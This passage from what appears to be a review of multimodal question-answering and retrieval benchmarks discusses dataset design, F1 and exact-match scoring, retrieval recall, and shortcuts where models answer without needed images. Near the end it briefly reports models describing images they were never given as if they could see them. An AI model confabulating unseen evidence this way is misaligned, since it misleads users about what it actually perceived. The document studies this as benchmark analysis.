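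Each modality then needed its own simple questions. A program generated the table questions from templates. The text questions came from the reading tests, which include real Google searches. Workers wrote the image questions, some about a single picture and others about a column of pictures, such as which of several statues include a horse.

The program joins these questions with three operations. Compose puts the answer to one question inside another. One question asks for the release year of a Chris Ellison film whose poster shows a man with a newspaper, which requires identifying the film from its poster and then finding the year in the table. Intersect keeps only the answers that two questions share, as in a question about an artist who is listed in a table for 2006 and also sings a particular song. Compare identifies two things and checks which has the larger number or earlier date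 in the table. The dataset has 16 question types, four simple and twelve joined.

The question about Ben Piazza's films uses Compare to find which came first, the one with Sylvester Stallone's son or the one with half of a woman's face on its poster. According to one paragraph, Stallone's son Sage made his debut in *Rocky V*. Some of the other paragraphs describe Italian comedies unrelated to Piazza. The poster with half a face is for *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*. The table dates *Rocky V* to 1990 and *Junie Moon* to 1970, so the answer is *Junie Moon*.

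The three sources are not equally necessary. Without the posters, a reader could work out that the other film was probably earlier, since *Rocky V* is near the end of the list, but couldn't name it. Without the paragraph, the reader could still find *Junie Moon* from its poster, and it would be a good guess because most of the other films in the table are later.

The joined questions sounded mechanical, so 971 workers rewrote them in ordinary English, at an average cost of 33 cents a question. Workers earned a bonus for moving far from the original wording, and another if a baseline model answered their first version correctly but failed on a revised one. Talmor and colleagues then added distractor paragraphs and, for questions about one picture, up to 15 other pictures from the same table. No distractor paragraph could contain the correct answer, so none could accidentally become a second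 source for it.

The finished dataset has 29,918 questions, of which 35.7% are cross-modal. About 60% need more than one step, so some multi-step questions use only one modality. More than half of the questions concern films or television.

### The first scores

Talmor and colleagues scored answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

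F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Christina Aguilera", a model that writes "Aguilera" has 100% precision and 50% recall, so its F1 is 67% and its exact-match score is zero. "Christina Applegate" would get an F1 of 50%, although it names the wrong person. An average F1 of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half the answers are right.

These were the average F1 scores on the test questions:

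| Who answered, and from what | One modality needed | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|
| Model, question only | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| Model, sources only, no question | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| AutoRouting | 58.8 less 1.7, or 57.1 | 38.2 |
| ImplicitDecomp | 58.8 | 51.7 |
| People | 92.5 | 90.1 |

AutoRouting predicts which modality holds the final answer and consults only that one. ImplicitDecomp predicts which of the 16 question types a question belongs to, answers the first hop from one modality, and passes the result to a model for the next hop. The two systems scored almost the same on questions that need one modality, but ImplicitDecomp scored 13.5 points higher on cross-modal ones, which is good evidence that the second source helps. However, AutoRouting still earned about three quarters of ImplicitDecomp's score on the cross-modal questions without combining sources, although those questions were designed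 to require it.

The model given only the question outscored the model given only the sources. Talmor and colleagues suggest this is because comparison questions often name one of the two candidates, so a model can be right half the time by guessing.

Nine experts answered 145 questions to set the human score. Their average F1 was 91.2, but when Talmor and colleagues checked the answers by hand, 94.5% were correct. The automatic score was therefore about three points lower only because some correct answers were worded differently from the reference answers.

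### Did the model follow the steps?

A correct final answer doesn't show that ImplicitDecomp followed the intended steps, so Talmor and colleagues looked at its intermediate answers. Its F1 on cross-modal questions averaged 63.9 when the first hop was right and 37.4 when it was wrong.

They concluded that the model relies on the first hop, and the gap supports this, although questions with an easy first hop may also be easier in other ways. The score of 37.4 on questions where the first hop was wrong is harder to explain, because AutoRouting scored almost the same without attempting a first hop. The overall score of 51.7 implies that the first hop was right on roughly 54% of the questions, so the other 46% supplied about a third of the model's total score.

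The same pattern is clearer on intersect questions, which require a model to find two lists and keep the overlap. The model's F1 was 33.5 on the first hop and 55.1 on the final answer. The final score shouldn't be higher than the first-hop score unless the second source often narrows the choice enough by itself.

Talmor and colleagues also read 50 of the joined questions and judged that 92% needed several hops. Of the other four, three had weak distractors, as when a question asks for a year and the sources mention only one. The fourth had a redundant clue, as when a question describes one of Donald Trump's television shows but only one show could fit. With a sample of 50, the true share could be from about 80% to 97%. The check also assumed that a reader has to find each fact in the sources, whereas a model that remembers Wikipedia can skip some of the hops.

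### Taking the pictures away

In *FCMR*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2024) object mainly that MultimodalQA is built from Wikipedia. Most large models train on Wikipedia, so the test may measure recall. They also object that only 205 of its questions, about 0.8%, need text, a table and an image together.

GPT-4o answered these 205 questions with and without the images. It got 63.4% exactly right with the images and 43.4% without them. One question required recognising a sports team by the skull in its logo, and GPT-4o still answered "Milwaukee Admirals" without seeing the logo.

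The Admirals example is a convincing case of recall, but it is less clear how much of the 43.4% came from remembered answers. GPT-4o still had the text and the table, which can narrow a question to a few candidates, as they do for Ben Piazza's films. Kim and colleagues compared its score with that of picking a random word, which was zero. Testing GPT-4o with no sources would have been a better comparison, because it would have separated what the model remembered from what it deduced.

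Sung, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made a similar objection in *CRIT* and built a dataset with invented text to stop models answering from memory. They started from photos paired with diagrams of the objects in them, and a language model added fictional people and ideas linked to those objects. In one example, the text says that a student called Elara Myles studies digital autonomy and that a laptop symbolises it. The question asks for the colour of the object that symbolises what she studies, and only the photo shows that the laptop is silver. Every chain of facts ends in an image, so the model can't get the last step from the text.

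To remove shortcuts, Sung and colleagues gave each question to three language models with the facts from only one modality, and deleted it if all three answered correctly. A question that one or two of them could answer stayed in. Twelve annotators then checked the test questions and kept 41%, mostly rejecting those with several defensible answers. The table below gives GPT-4o's scores on the resulting test and on the earlier ones, as percentages of questions answered exactly right:

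| Questions | Source | With images | Without images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModalQA, three modalities needed | Kim and colleagues | 63.4 | 43.4 | 20.0 |
| MultiModalQA, all multi-hop questions | *CRIT* | 48.8 | 42.9 | 5.9 |
| FCMR, hard level | Kim and colleagues | 24.4 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| CRIT | *CRIT* | 28.0 | 10.5 | 17.5 |

Many of MultiModalQA's multi-hop questions combine only text and tables, so the overall drop of 5.9 points without pictures can understate how much the other questions depend on them. If three in ten questions needed a picture and the score on those fell 20 points without it, the overall drop would be six points. The two studies also set up the task differently, and GPT-4o did better on the supposedly hardest questions in one than on the wider set in the other. Only the differences within each study are worth comparing.

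CRIT's drop is large relative to its score, so GPT-4o needed the images for most of the questions it answered correctly. Even with all the evidence, it answered only 28% correctly. Longer chains don't explain the low score, since it got 28.4% on two-hop questions and 32.5% on five-hop ones. Sung and colleagues attribute this to the extra hops usually being in text, which models handle well, while the errors come from finding the right detail in an image. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in CrossModalQA, where three-hop questions were harder than two-hop or four-hop ones, probably because the three-hop group includes the image-comparison questions.

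### Company reports and charts

To replace MultiModalQA, Kim and colleagues built FCMR from the annual reports and financial statements of 101 large American companies. Each problem has a text, a table and a chart about three companies, followed by three statements, and the model must list exactly the true ones. The researchers removed the chart's figures from the table, so the model can't find them there. At the hard level, checking a statement requires the text, the table and the chart. For a typical statement, the model must use the table and chart to identify a company, then use the text to check a claim about its rental income.

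Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main comparison, solved 75.4% of the easy problems, 50.8% of the medium and 30.4% of the hard. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, solved 43% of a sample of 100 hard problems. Guessing solves about 12%, because there are eight possible lists.

FCMR's all-or-nothing scoring makes models look worse on the hard level than they are. Claude judged 65.7% of individual statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A model with that accuracy on each of three independent statements would get all three right 28% of the time, close to Claude's 30.4%. The supplement to *CRIT* calls the all-or-nothing rule overly strict and scores each statement separately. Still, GPT-4o's accuracy fell nearly to chance without the charts, so FCMR does require them.

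Kim and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 40 hard problems to find where it went wrong. The models usually identified which facts they needed and whether to look in the text, table or chart. They failed most often when reading the fact from that source, typically the second source they used. Much of what looks like a failure to combine evidence was a failure to read a chart. On the easy problems, charts accounted for 75% of the errors the researchers found in a sample of Claude's answers. Converting the charts into tables raised Claude's score on hard problems from 30.4% to 36.1%.

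*WikiMixQA* (Foroutan, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions about tables and charts from Wikipedia. GPT-4-turbo wrote the questions, and three students kept those that required two sources to answer. Nearly half of the questions pair two tables, so they require combining facts but not modalities. GPT-4o scored 71.6% on these and 71.2% on questions that pair a table with a chart, so adding a second modality made no visible difference.

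Foroutan and colleagues ran each model with no sources, with the two relevant sources, and with images of the whole Wikipedia page. These are the results in per cent, where guessing would give 25%:

| Who answered | No sources | Two relevant sources | Whole page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3 | 70.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.7 | 69.5 | 23.5 |
| People | not tested | 87.5 | not tested |

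Without sources, most models did worse than guessing, perhaps because they declined to answer. GPT-4o beat chance by eight points, so it could answer some questions from memory. The fall between the last two columns is much larger. Models that could use a table and a chart when given them directly often couldn't find them in a long page. Foroutan and colleagues didn't test the models with only one of the two sources, so the claim that both are necessary depends on the students' judgement.

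### MultiModalQA scores in 2025 and 2026

Despite these objections, MultiModalQA is still in use. *VT-Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for models that work with images and tables, includes it. *MMAPG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of systems from 2021 onwards. On cross-modal questions, the best F1 rose from 51.7 for ImplicitDecomp to 65.7 for ETG. The paper's own system reached 65.0 without special training, about ten points below its score of 75.4 on questions that need only one modality. The system also did well on WebQA, a test with text and images from the web.

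Mezzi, Massacci and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores, in *EDMA*. Their method has a model list the conditions an answer must meet and check every paragraph, image and table row against them. It then uses facts from one modality to rule out candidates in another, following the route that eliminates the most. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method reached an F1 of 83.5 and an exact-match score of 82.8%. It makes 143 to 182 model calls per question.

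Much of the improvement in exact match comes from matching the wording of the reference answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step in one call, matched the reference answer exactly 61.4% of the time. When a language model judged the answers by meaning, the same approach scored 87.4%, against 88.9% for the full method. The best human figure, from Talmor and colleagues' hand check, is 94.5%. The comparison with people is rough, because the judges and the questions differ, but it suggests that current models are much closer to human performance than the F1 scores of 2021 to 2025 imply.

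On ManyModalQA, the same judge scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 93.5% when it answered directly and 94.5% when it used the method. The exact-match scores in this comparison are all even numbers, which suggests a sample of 50 questions. Small differences mean little in a sample that size, but choosing the right modality no longer seems to be an obstacle.

Mezzi and colleagues didn't report results for cross-modal questions separately, but they tested a version of their method that never uses one modality to filter another and answers from a single modality's evidence. The average judged score across six models fell from 79.3% to 64.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 88.9% to 77.8%. They consider the drop consistent with about 35% of the questions requiring cross-modal reasoning. But if Claude did as well on those questions as on the rest with the full method, and couldn't answer any of them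 from one modality, its score should have fallen by about 31 points instead of 11. By this estimate, Claude kept around two thirds of its score on the cross-modal questions without combining modalities.

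## Finding the evidence in large collections of text and images, 2021 to 2026

Most of the tests described so far give the model the evidence, sometimes among a few distractors. Finding the evidence can be harder than using it. GPT-4o scored 16 points lower on WikiMixQA when given a whole Wikipedia page instead of just the two relevant sources. Since 2021, researchers have built tests in which the evidence is among thousands or millions of texts and images. Most of these tests also measure how well models answer without searching and when given the correct evidence, to distinguish failed searches from misread sources.

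### How a search works

Most systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds material and passes it to a model that writes the answer. The program first divides the collection into units, such as paragraphs, single images, or images with their captions. A neural network called an encoder then converts each unit into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder is trained so that the vectors of related items point in similar directions. The stored vectors form the index.

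When a question arrives, the encoder converts it into a vector as well, and the program compares it with those in the index. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the vector of one unit. The program multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The search returns the units with the highest similarity, for example the top five or ten.

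The encoder processes the collection in advance, so each search is quick, but it has to reduce every unit to a vector without knowing the question. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each of the best candidates and reorders them. This is more accurate but much slower. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *WebQA*, estimated that their reranker would need about three years to check all 930,000 texts and images in their collection against every test question. Reranking only the 20 best candidates per question still doubled the F1 score for choosing the right sources, from 12% to 24%. The system then passes the final selection to the answering model.

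Researchers score the search separately from the answer. Suppose a question asks how many arches two bridges by the same engineer have in total. Answering it takes an article that names the bridges and a photo of each, so there are three pieces of gold evidence. The top five results contain the article, one of the photos and three irrelevant items. These are the usual scores:

| Measure | Definition | Score |
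|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the gold evidence that is in the results | 2/3 |
| Precision | Share of the results that are gold evidence | 2/5 |
| Hit rate | 1 if the results include any gold evidence, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Complete recall | 1 if the results include all the gold evidence, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The hit rate is perfect and the recall looks respectable, but nobody could answer the question from these results because the second bridge's arches are missing. *DocHop-QA* (Park, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with questions about biomedical articles. The best of the three search programs it tested had an average recall of 76% in its top five results, but found everything a question needed only 39% of the time. Small gaps in recall add up quickly when a question needs several snippets, since a program that found each one independently 76% of the time would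 find all of four snippets only 33% of the time.

### Why a shared index can favour text

A system that searches both texts and images can store their vectors in one shared index or in a separate index for each. A shared index seems simpler, since the best results should rank highest whether they are texts or images. It requires an encoder that handles both, such as CLIP, which was trained on millions of images paired with text.

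A question's similarity to a text and its similarity to an image may not be on the same scale. Suppose someone asks what colour a mosque's dome is. The right photo scores 0.30, the highest of any photo, but articles about other mosques score 0.60 and articles about railways 0.45. The search has ranked the photos correctly, yet it returns only text. CLIP is prone to this, probably because its training compares images with texts but never texts with each other, so nothing puts the two kinds of score on the same scale.

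Chang and colleagues found an extreme case in which CLIP rated every text as more similar to a question than any image. Their collection has 540,000 texts, so the best-matching image could rank no higher than 540,001st. A search that returned 2,000 candidates therefore had zero recall on questions answered by images. Recall rose to 91% when the researchers restricted the search to images, so the vectors already contained the information needed to find the right image.

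On WebQA, a classifier that reads only the question can tell almost perfectly whether the answer is in images or text, so the system can search just one index. This works only because every WebQA question has its answer in one or the other. A cross-modal question needs evidence from both, so the system has to search both indexes and decide how many results to take from each.

### What WebQA measured

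WebQA has nearly 47,000 questions written by crowd workers. The model gets only the question, and must find the evidence and answer in a full sentence. Image questions require one or two images, and nearly all text questions require at least two passages. One question asks at which of two festivals, in Austria and Japan, a castle is visible in the background. Each image has a short description that names the place or object, but only the photos show whether there is a castle. So image questions require some text, but never a fact from a separate document.

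Chang and colleagues trained a model called VLP on these questions. It answered 50.4% of the text questions correctly when given the correct sources, compared with 18.1% from the question alone. On image questions, the correct sources made almost no difference. VLP got 2.8% of colour questions right with the correct photos and 3.9% without them, while people got 95.8%. The score without photos was low because the researchers had made guessing harder, choosing test questions whose common answers differed from those in training. But a model that could recognise the colours would have done much better with the photos.

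Chang and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a text-only model from OpenAI, by giving it written descriptions of the images. It scored higher than VLP on every kind of question, but again the sources helped mainly with text questions. On image questions that offered a choice, such as the one about the festivals, it scored 70.1% both with and without the sources. This is partly because an answer to these questions gets full marks for accuracy if it contains the right words, so an answer that names both festivals counts as correct. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the scoring.

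VLP judged each candidate source on its own. Yarrabelly and Mittal (2025), in *Multimodal Multihop Source Retrieval for Web Question Answering*, argue that this doesn't suit questions that need several sources, because the relevance of one can depend on another. In the bridge example, a photo of the second bridge looks irrelevant without the article that names it. They connected the candidates in a network so information could pass between them, which raised the F1 score for choosing sources by 4.6%, even though their model was much smaller than VLP.

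### Questions that come with a picture

Other search tests include a photo with each question. InfoSeek and Encyclopedic VQA, both from 2023, each have about a million such examples. The model must recognise what the photo shows, such as a particular building or species, and then find a fact about it in Wikipedia. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *M3-VQA*, point out that the photos in both tests focus on one thing and that the questions take at most two searches. MuRAG, from 2022, was an early model that answered open questions using retrieved text and images.

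Ma and colleagues made the task harder with M3-VQA, whose questions involve several things, some pictured and some named in the text. The dataset has 13,125 combinations of image, question and answer, along with a collection of Wikipedia pages for about two million subjects. Some questions require a chain of steps. For example, one question shows a photo of a stadium and asks which country the stadium's main sport comes from. The model has to identify the stadium, find out that it is used for football, and then look up where football began. Other questions require the model to look up several things independently, such as the origins of several cat breeds to find which country most of them come from.

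The researchers gave models different amounts of help to see where they had trouble. Averaged over seven models, the score was 15.6% from the question alone and 24.5% with the image. Telling the models the names of the things involved raised it to 34.7%, and giving them the exact sentences they needed raised it to only 49.9%. About 40% of the gain from 24.5% to 49.9% came from knowing what the pictures and questions referred to, and the rest came from having the facts. Some of the score without evidence reflects partial credit, such as half a point for naming one of two correct countries.

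Ma and colleagues also supplied the gold evidence one piece at a time. On three-hop chains, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 26.2% with none of the evidence, 35.3% with one piece, 45.7% with two and 59.5% with all three. Each missing piece cut the score by about a quarter, as one would expect if the model could fill any gap from memory, or guess past it, about three times in four. A smaller model from the same family shows almost the same pattern. A model that depended entirely on the evidence would have gained little from the first two pieces, because it would have needed all three to complete the chain. The score on such a chain therefore depends on both the search and the model's memory, and a question written with three hops may need only one or two successful searches.

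The simplest search used the whole question as one text query and the whole image as one image query, so a single query had to cover several things at once. In a second version, GPT-4o planned the search. It used another model to cut out the separate objects in the image, broke the question into simple parts, and revised later steps based on what it found. All seven models scored higher with this version. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 36.6% to 38.9%, and a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model rose from 25.7% to 31.2%.

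In these tests, a photo is mostly a clue to the right text. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *MRAG-Bench*, argue that other images are sometimes more useful than text. For example, someone who sees a car from directly above may not recognise it, and an article about the car won't help, but a photo of its front will. MRAG-Bench has 1,353 multiple-choice questions, each with a photo whose subject is hard to recognise because of an unusual angle, a missing part or a physical change. The evidence to find is clearer photos of the same thing.

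People's accuracy on MRAG-Bench rose from 38.5% to 61.4% with photos found by a search program, and to 71.6% with photos chosen by hand. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points from the search program's photos and 5.8 from the hand-picked ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model makes poor use of visual evidence. Comparing the gains directly is a little unfair, because GPT-4o already recognised most of the objects and so had less room to improve. It scored 68.7% without photos and 74.5% with the hand-picked ones, ahead of people in both cases. But the hand-picked photos also removed a smaller share of its errors, 19% compared with 54% for people.

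All ten open models improved with the hand-picked photos, but nine did worse with the photos from the search than with none because they could not ignore bad ones.

### Long documents

Companies and researchers often want to search a set of long reports instead of an encyclopedia. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering* (Dong, Chang and colleagues) presents MMDocRAG, a 2025 test of 4,055 questions about 222 documents that average 67 pages. The test divides each document into "quotes", meaning paragraphs, tables, charts or figures. The model has to find the relevant quotes, an average of 2.7 per question, and write an answer that includes the figures it relies on. About 62% of the questions need more than one kind of evidence, counting tables and charts as separate kinds.

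In the top 20 results, the best text-based search program found 49.5% of the relevant text and 73.7% of the relevant images and tables, while the best image-based program found 36.0% of the text and 84.3% of the images and tables. A combination of a text-based and an image-based program, with 12 of the 20 places reserved for text and 8 for images, found 47.7% and 85.2%. Reserving places is a simple way to keep one type of evidence from filling the results, but it helps less when a question needs mostly text or mostly images.

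Dong and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write answers, which another model graded from 0 to 5 for qualities such as reasoning, accuracy and fluency. The average grade was 4.14 when GPT-4.1 received 20 candidate quotes that included all the relevant ones. It fell to 3.53 with one search program that found 71% of the relevant quotes, and was 3.79 with four programs and expanded queries that found 85%. Because the grade includes fluency, a half-point gap may understate the difference in how often the facts are right. There is no score for answers written without any search, so it is unclear how much the documents contributed to the 4.14.

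GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 70.2% when picking the relevant quotes from the 20 candidates, even though the candidates included every relevant quote. Across models, relevant quotes were more likely to be picked if they were at the start of the list, so the order of search results also matters.

In another comparison, the researchers replaced each image with a detailed description written by another model. GPT-4.1's grade dropped only from 4.14 to 4.07, so a high grade on MMDocRAG is weak evidence that a model can combine text with images directly. The result doesn't show that the images were unnecessary, because a model had to look at them to write the descriptions.

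DocHop-QA has 11,379 questions about biomedical articles, written mostly by a language model from templates. A typical question asks what the main challenges in an area are and how a certain method addresses them. The answers draw on paragraphs and tables from one or more articles. Park and colleagues say the test concentrates on combining evidence and does not model a complete search. Pictures play a small part in the test. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32.1 with the text and images of the pages and 28.8 with the text alone. The scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, which is a rough guide to correctness.

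The dataset also has many incomplete reference answers. A language model graded whether the marked evidence for each of the 11,379 questions was enough for a full answer, and 24% of the questions scored below 3 on a four-point scale. On those questions, a model could lose marks for writing a better answer than the reference.

### How much of the gap does search close?

The useful measure of a search system is how far it moves a model's score from its level without search towards its level with gold evidence. The table gives this measure for the five tests that report all three scores.

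| Test | Answering model | No search | Real search | Gold evidence | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | VLP | 22.2 | 27.2 | 40.4 | 27% |
| MRAG-Bench | GPT-4o | 68.7 | 69.0 | 74.5 | 5% |
| M3-VQA | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.6 | 38.9 | 58.4 | 24% |
| DocHop-QA | Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.2 | 28.2 | 48.5 | 47% |
| CrossModalQA | GPT-4o | 24.3 | 19.2 | 66.1 | below zero |

The rows use different measures, so only the last column allows a rough comparison. In M3-VQA and MRAG-Bench, the model still has the question's photo when it does no search. The DocHop-QA scores measure word overlap on 50 questions. The perfect-search scores also overstate what a real search could achieve, because gold evidence contains no irrelevant items and is therefore easier to use. Still, search closed less than half the gap to perfect search on every test, and on CrossModalQA it widened the gap.

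### CrossModalQA

CrossModalQA, published in September 2026, has 1,863 questions, 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 images. The model gets only a written question and must find both the articles and the images. Cai and colleagues left pictures out of the questions because a picture gives a search program something to match directly, and because people often remember what a thing looks like without having a photo of it.

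The questions follow five reasoning paths:

- **Vision to text.** The question describes how something looks, and the answer is a written fact about it, such as the country of a cathedral with certain towers and windows.
- **Text to vision.** Written facts identify something, and the answer is a detail of its appearance, such as the colour of the cap in a portrait held by a certain museum.
- **Vision to text to vision.** A description identifies one thing, written facts lead from it to another, and the answer is something visible in the second, such as the main colour of a hotel's logo.
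- **Multi-image intersection.** The question describes several things, and the answer is what they share, such as an architectural style.
- **Image set.** Written facts define a group, and the model must compare pictures of its members, for example to find which plants in a genus have yellow flowers.

To build the questions, Cai and colleagues turned the articles into a network of facts and attached pictures to the things in it. A program picked out small connected parts of the network, and GPT-5.4 wrote a question for each part. The average question needs 3.50 hops, and more than 40% need at least four.

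The researchers tested three search setups, all with GPT-4o writing the answers. M²RAG searches articles and images together. The other two are versions of mKG-RAG, one searching text and the other images. The table shows M²RAG's results on each path, beside GPT-4o's scores with no search and with gold evidence. Hit rate and recall are for the top five results, and the answer scores are percentages of questions answered exactly right.

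| Reasoning path | Hit rate | Recall | M²RAG answers | No search | Gold images only | Gold images and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision to text | 70.2 | 36.9 | 11.7 | 20.2 | 30.9 | 77.3 |
| Text to vision | 85.1 | 49.0 | 17.8 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
| Vision to text to vision | 58.6 | 23.9 | 15.1 | 37.2 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Multi-image intersection | 59.1 | 23.4 | 19.7 | 21.7 | 43.5 | 82.9 |
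| Image set | 85.9 | 27.8 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| All | 71.0 | 32.2 | 14.2 | 24.3 | 50.2 | 66.1 |

The image-set row shows the same problem as the bridge example on a larger scale. M²RAG found at least one relevant item for 86% of these questions but only 28% of the evidence needed to answer them, and it answered fewer than 5% correctly.

On every path, GPT-4o gave more exactly right answers from memory than with M²RAG's results. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the results being incomplete and full of irrelevant material, and about four in five of the top results were irrelevant. But the exact score gives no credit to an answer with one wrong or missing fact. By F1, which gives partial credit, GPT-4o did about as well with M²RAG (27.5) as alone (27.6), and it did better with M²RAG on vision-to-text questions (28.2 against 20.9). So the search found useful facts, but GPT-4o mixed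 them with wrong ones or left some out.

Both versions of mKG-RAG did worse overall on both measures than answering without search. The comparison puts mKG-RAG at a disadvantage because its original search program was designed for questions with a picture and had to be adapted to questions without one.

Oddly, on the two paths that end in a picture, GPT-4o did better with only the gold images than with the images and the articles together, by 2.4 points on text-to-vision questions and 4.6 on vision-to-text-to-vision questions. Cai and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the gold image reveals what the model should have worked out from the articles.

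The shortcut explains why the articles were unnecessary but not why they lowered scores, since a model could still take it with the articles present. The likely reason is distraction, which also made open models worse on MRAG-Bench, although here the extra material was relevant. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, lost 5.2 and 7.0 points on the same two paths when it received the articles as well, which supports this explanation. The differences for GPT-4o alone could be chance, since each path has fewer than 400 questions on average, but the same pattern in both models makes that less likely.

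Cai and colleagues also conclude that better search matters more than a better answering model. Giving GPT-4o the gold evidence added 42 points to its score, while replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o added 4.5. But the two models are only one step apart and both date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how a current model would do. A model that has memorised more of Wikipedia would probably score higher without search.

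The highest achievable score is also unclear. The researchers checked the questions using rules and a language model, but there is no human score, and some descriptions may fit more than one thing. The example question they gave GPT-5.4 to imitate describes a cathedral with two square towers and a rose window, which fits many cathedrals in several countries. If the finished questions include some like this, even a perfect search could not settle them, and part of the 34% that GPT-4o got wrong with gold evidence may be due to ambiguous questions.

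### Searching with a picture and a change

In composed image retrieval, each request is a picture plus a written change to it, and the search is supposed to combine the two. The clearest case in the audit that Attimonelli and colleagues published in May 2026 is CIRR, a benchmark of 4,170 requests over 21,552 images of everyday scenes.

For 83.6% of CIRR's requests, at least one of the eleven systems could find the target from the text or the image alone. Another 6.5% could be solved only with both, and no system solved the remaining 9.9%. The written change was enough by itself for about three quarters of all requests. A request for three bottles of soft drink, for example, describes most of the target, whatever the first picture shows.

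The system that found the most shortcuts could solve only 64.4% of the requests using just one modality. The higher number fairly describes the benchmark, but no one system could take all those shortcuts.

Human annotators checked all 271 requests in this 6.5% and judged 147 of them, or 3.5% of the benchmark, to be well formed. The most common fault in the others was that the request fitted many images equally well. CIRR accepts only one image as correct, so a search program could return a good match and get no credit.

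The other benchmarks have different weaknesses. The version of CIRCO tested has only 220 requests. Of these, 74.5% had a shortcut, but 24.1% required both modalities, and most of those were well formed. For more than half the requests in LaSCo, every system failed. Annotators sampled some of these and found only 31% well formed, so bad requests account for much of the benchmark's difficulty.

One of the strongest systems on CIRR, Qwen3-VL-8B, put the correct image in its top ten for 70.1% of all requests, but for 24.1% of the well-formed requests without shortcuts. Some of this drop was to be expected, because Attimonelli and colleagues had removed every request that this or any other system could solve from one modality, and these were bound to include many easy ones. Still, only about 120 of the roughly 2,920 requests that Qwen3-VL-8B solved had no shortcut.

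Qwen3-VL-8B still needed both the text and the picture for some of the other 2,800 requests that another system could solve from the text. Having both helped it considerably, as it found the correct image for 70.1% of the requests with both, 46.6% with the text alone and 18.2% with the picture alone. The 70.1% therefore includes some combining of evidence, but we can't tell how much, because one modality is so often enough on this benchmark.

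## High scores with the images removed, 2023 to 2026

In searches that combined a picture with a written request to change it, the request alone was often enough to find the right image. Tests that give the model the image have a similar problem. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues' model answered half of the VQA questions without seeing the photos. A decade later, much stronger models answered nearly half the questions in expert-level exams without the images, and often described the missing images in detail as if they could see them.

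### Exam questions with pictures

Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) designed *MMMU* to require expert knowledge as well as visual perception. They collected 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, including art, business, medicine and engineering. The images range from charts and maps to chemical structures, and the questions usually have four options. One question asks whether the trend in an image is best explained by migration to Central Asia, pathogens spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions or famine. A student could probably guess the answer without the image by considering which of these a history exam is likely to chart.

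Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, found that Google's Gemini Pro answered 42.9% of MMMU's questions correctly without the images. They attributed this to questions whose wording revealed the answer and questions that had leaked into the models' training data. For their benchmark, MMStar, they discarded questions that text-only models could answer, checked the rest by hand and kept 1,500.

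Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) corrected flaws in MMMU with *MMMU-Pro*. They found that some questions had little to do with their images. Other questions would require a person to see the image, but a model could use what it already knew to pick the likely answer from the options.

The researchers first filtered the questions. Four text-only models answered each question ten times without the image, and had to give an answer even if they said they needed to see it. The researchers deleted a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times. This rarely removes a question by luck, since a model guessing at random among four options would be right more than five times on only about 2% of questions. The filter is also lenient, because a question can stay in even if two of the models always get it right, or if all four can narrow it down to two options.

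The researchers also raised the number of options from four to ten and made a version that puts the question inside the image, as in a screenshot. After these changes, scores were 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on MMMU, according to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. The extra options alone would lower the score of a model that was partly guessing, so the filter doesn't explain the whole drop.

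### MMMU-Pro scores in late 2026

The leading laboratories seem to have stopped reporting MMMU-Pro for their newest models. It is missing from the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 and from Google DeepMind's tables for Gemini 4. Google's tables include tests with charts, engineering drawings and long videos, and OpenAI's include a test of finding items on a computer screen. The highest laboratory-reported MMMU-Pro score listed on LLM Stats is 81.2%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

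Independent testers have more recent figures. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page gives 89% for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, and 88% for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) leaderboard on September 1 with 90.6%, and the top twelve models were within three points of one another. Vals AI has stopped running the test because scores have saturated. Human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on the original MMMU, so the best models now match or exceed the best experts, though on a somewhat different set of questions.

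Neither leaderboard shows what these models would score without the images. The most detailed evidence on that comes from models released in 2025.

### Descriptions of images that were never sent

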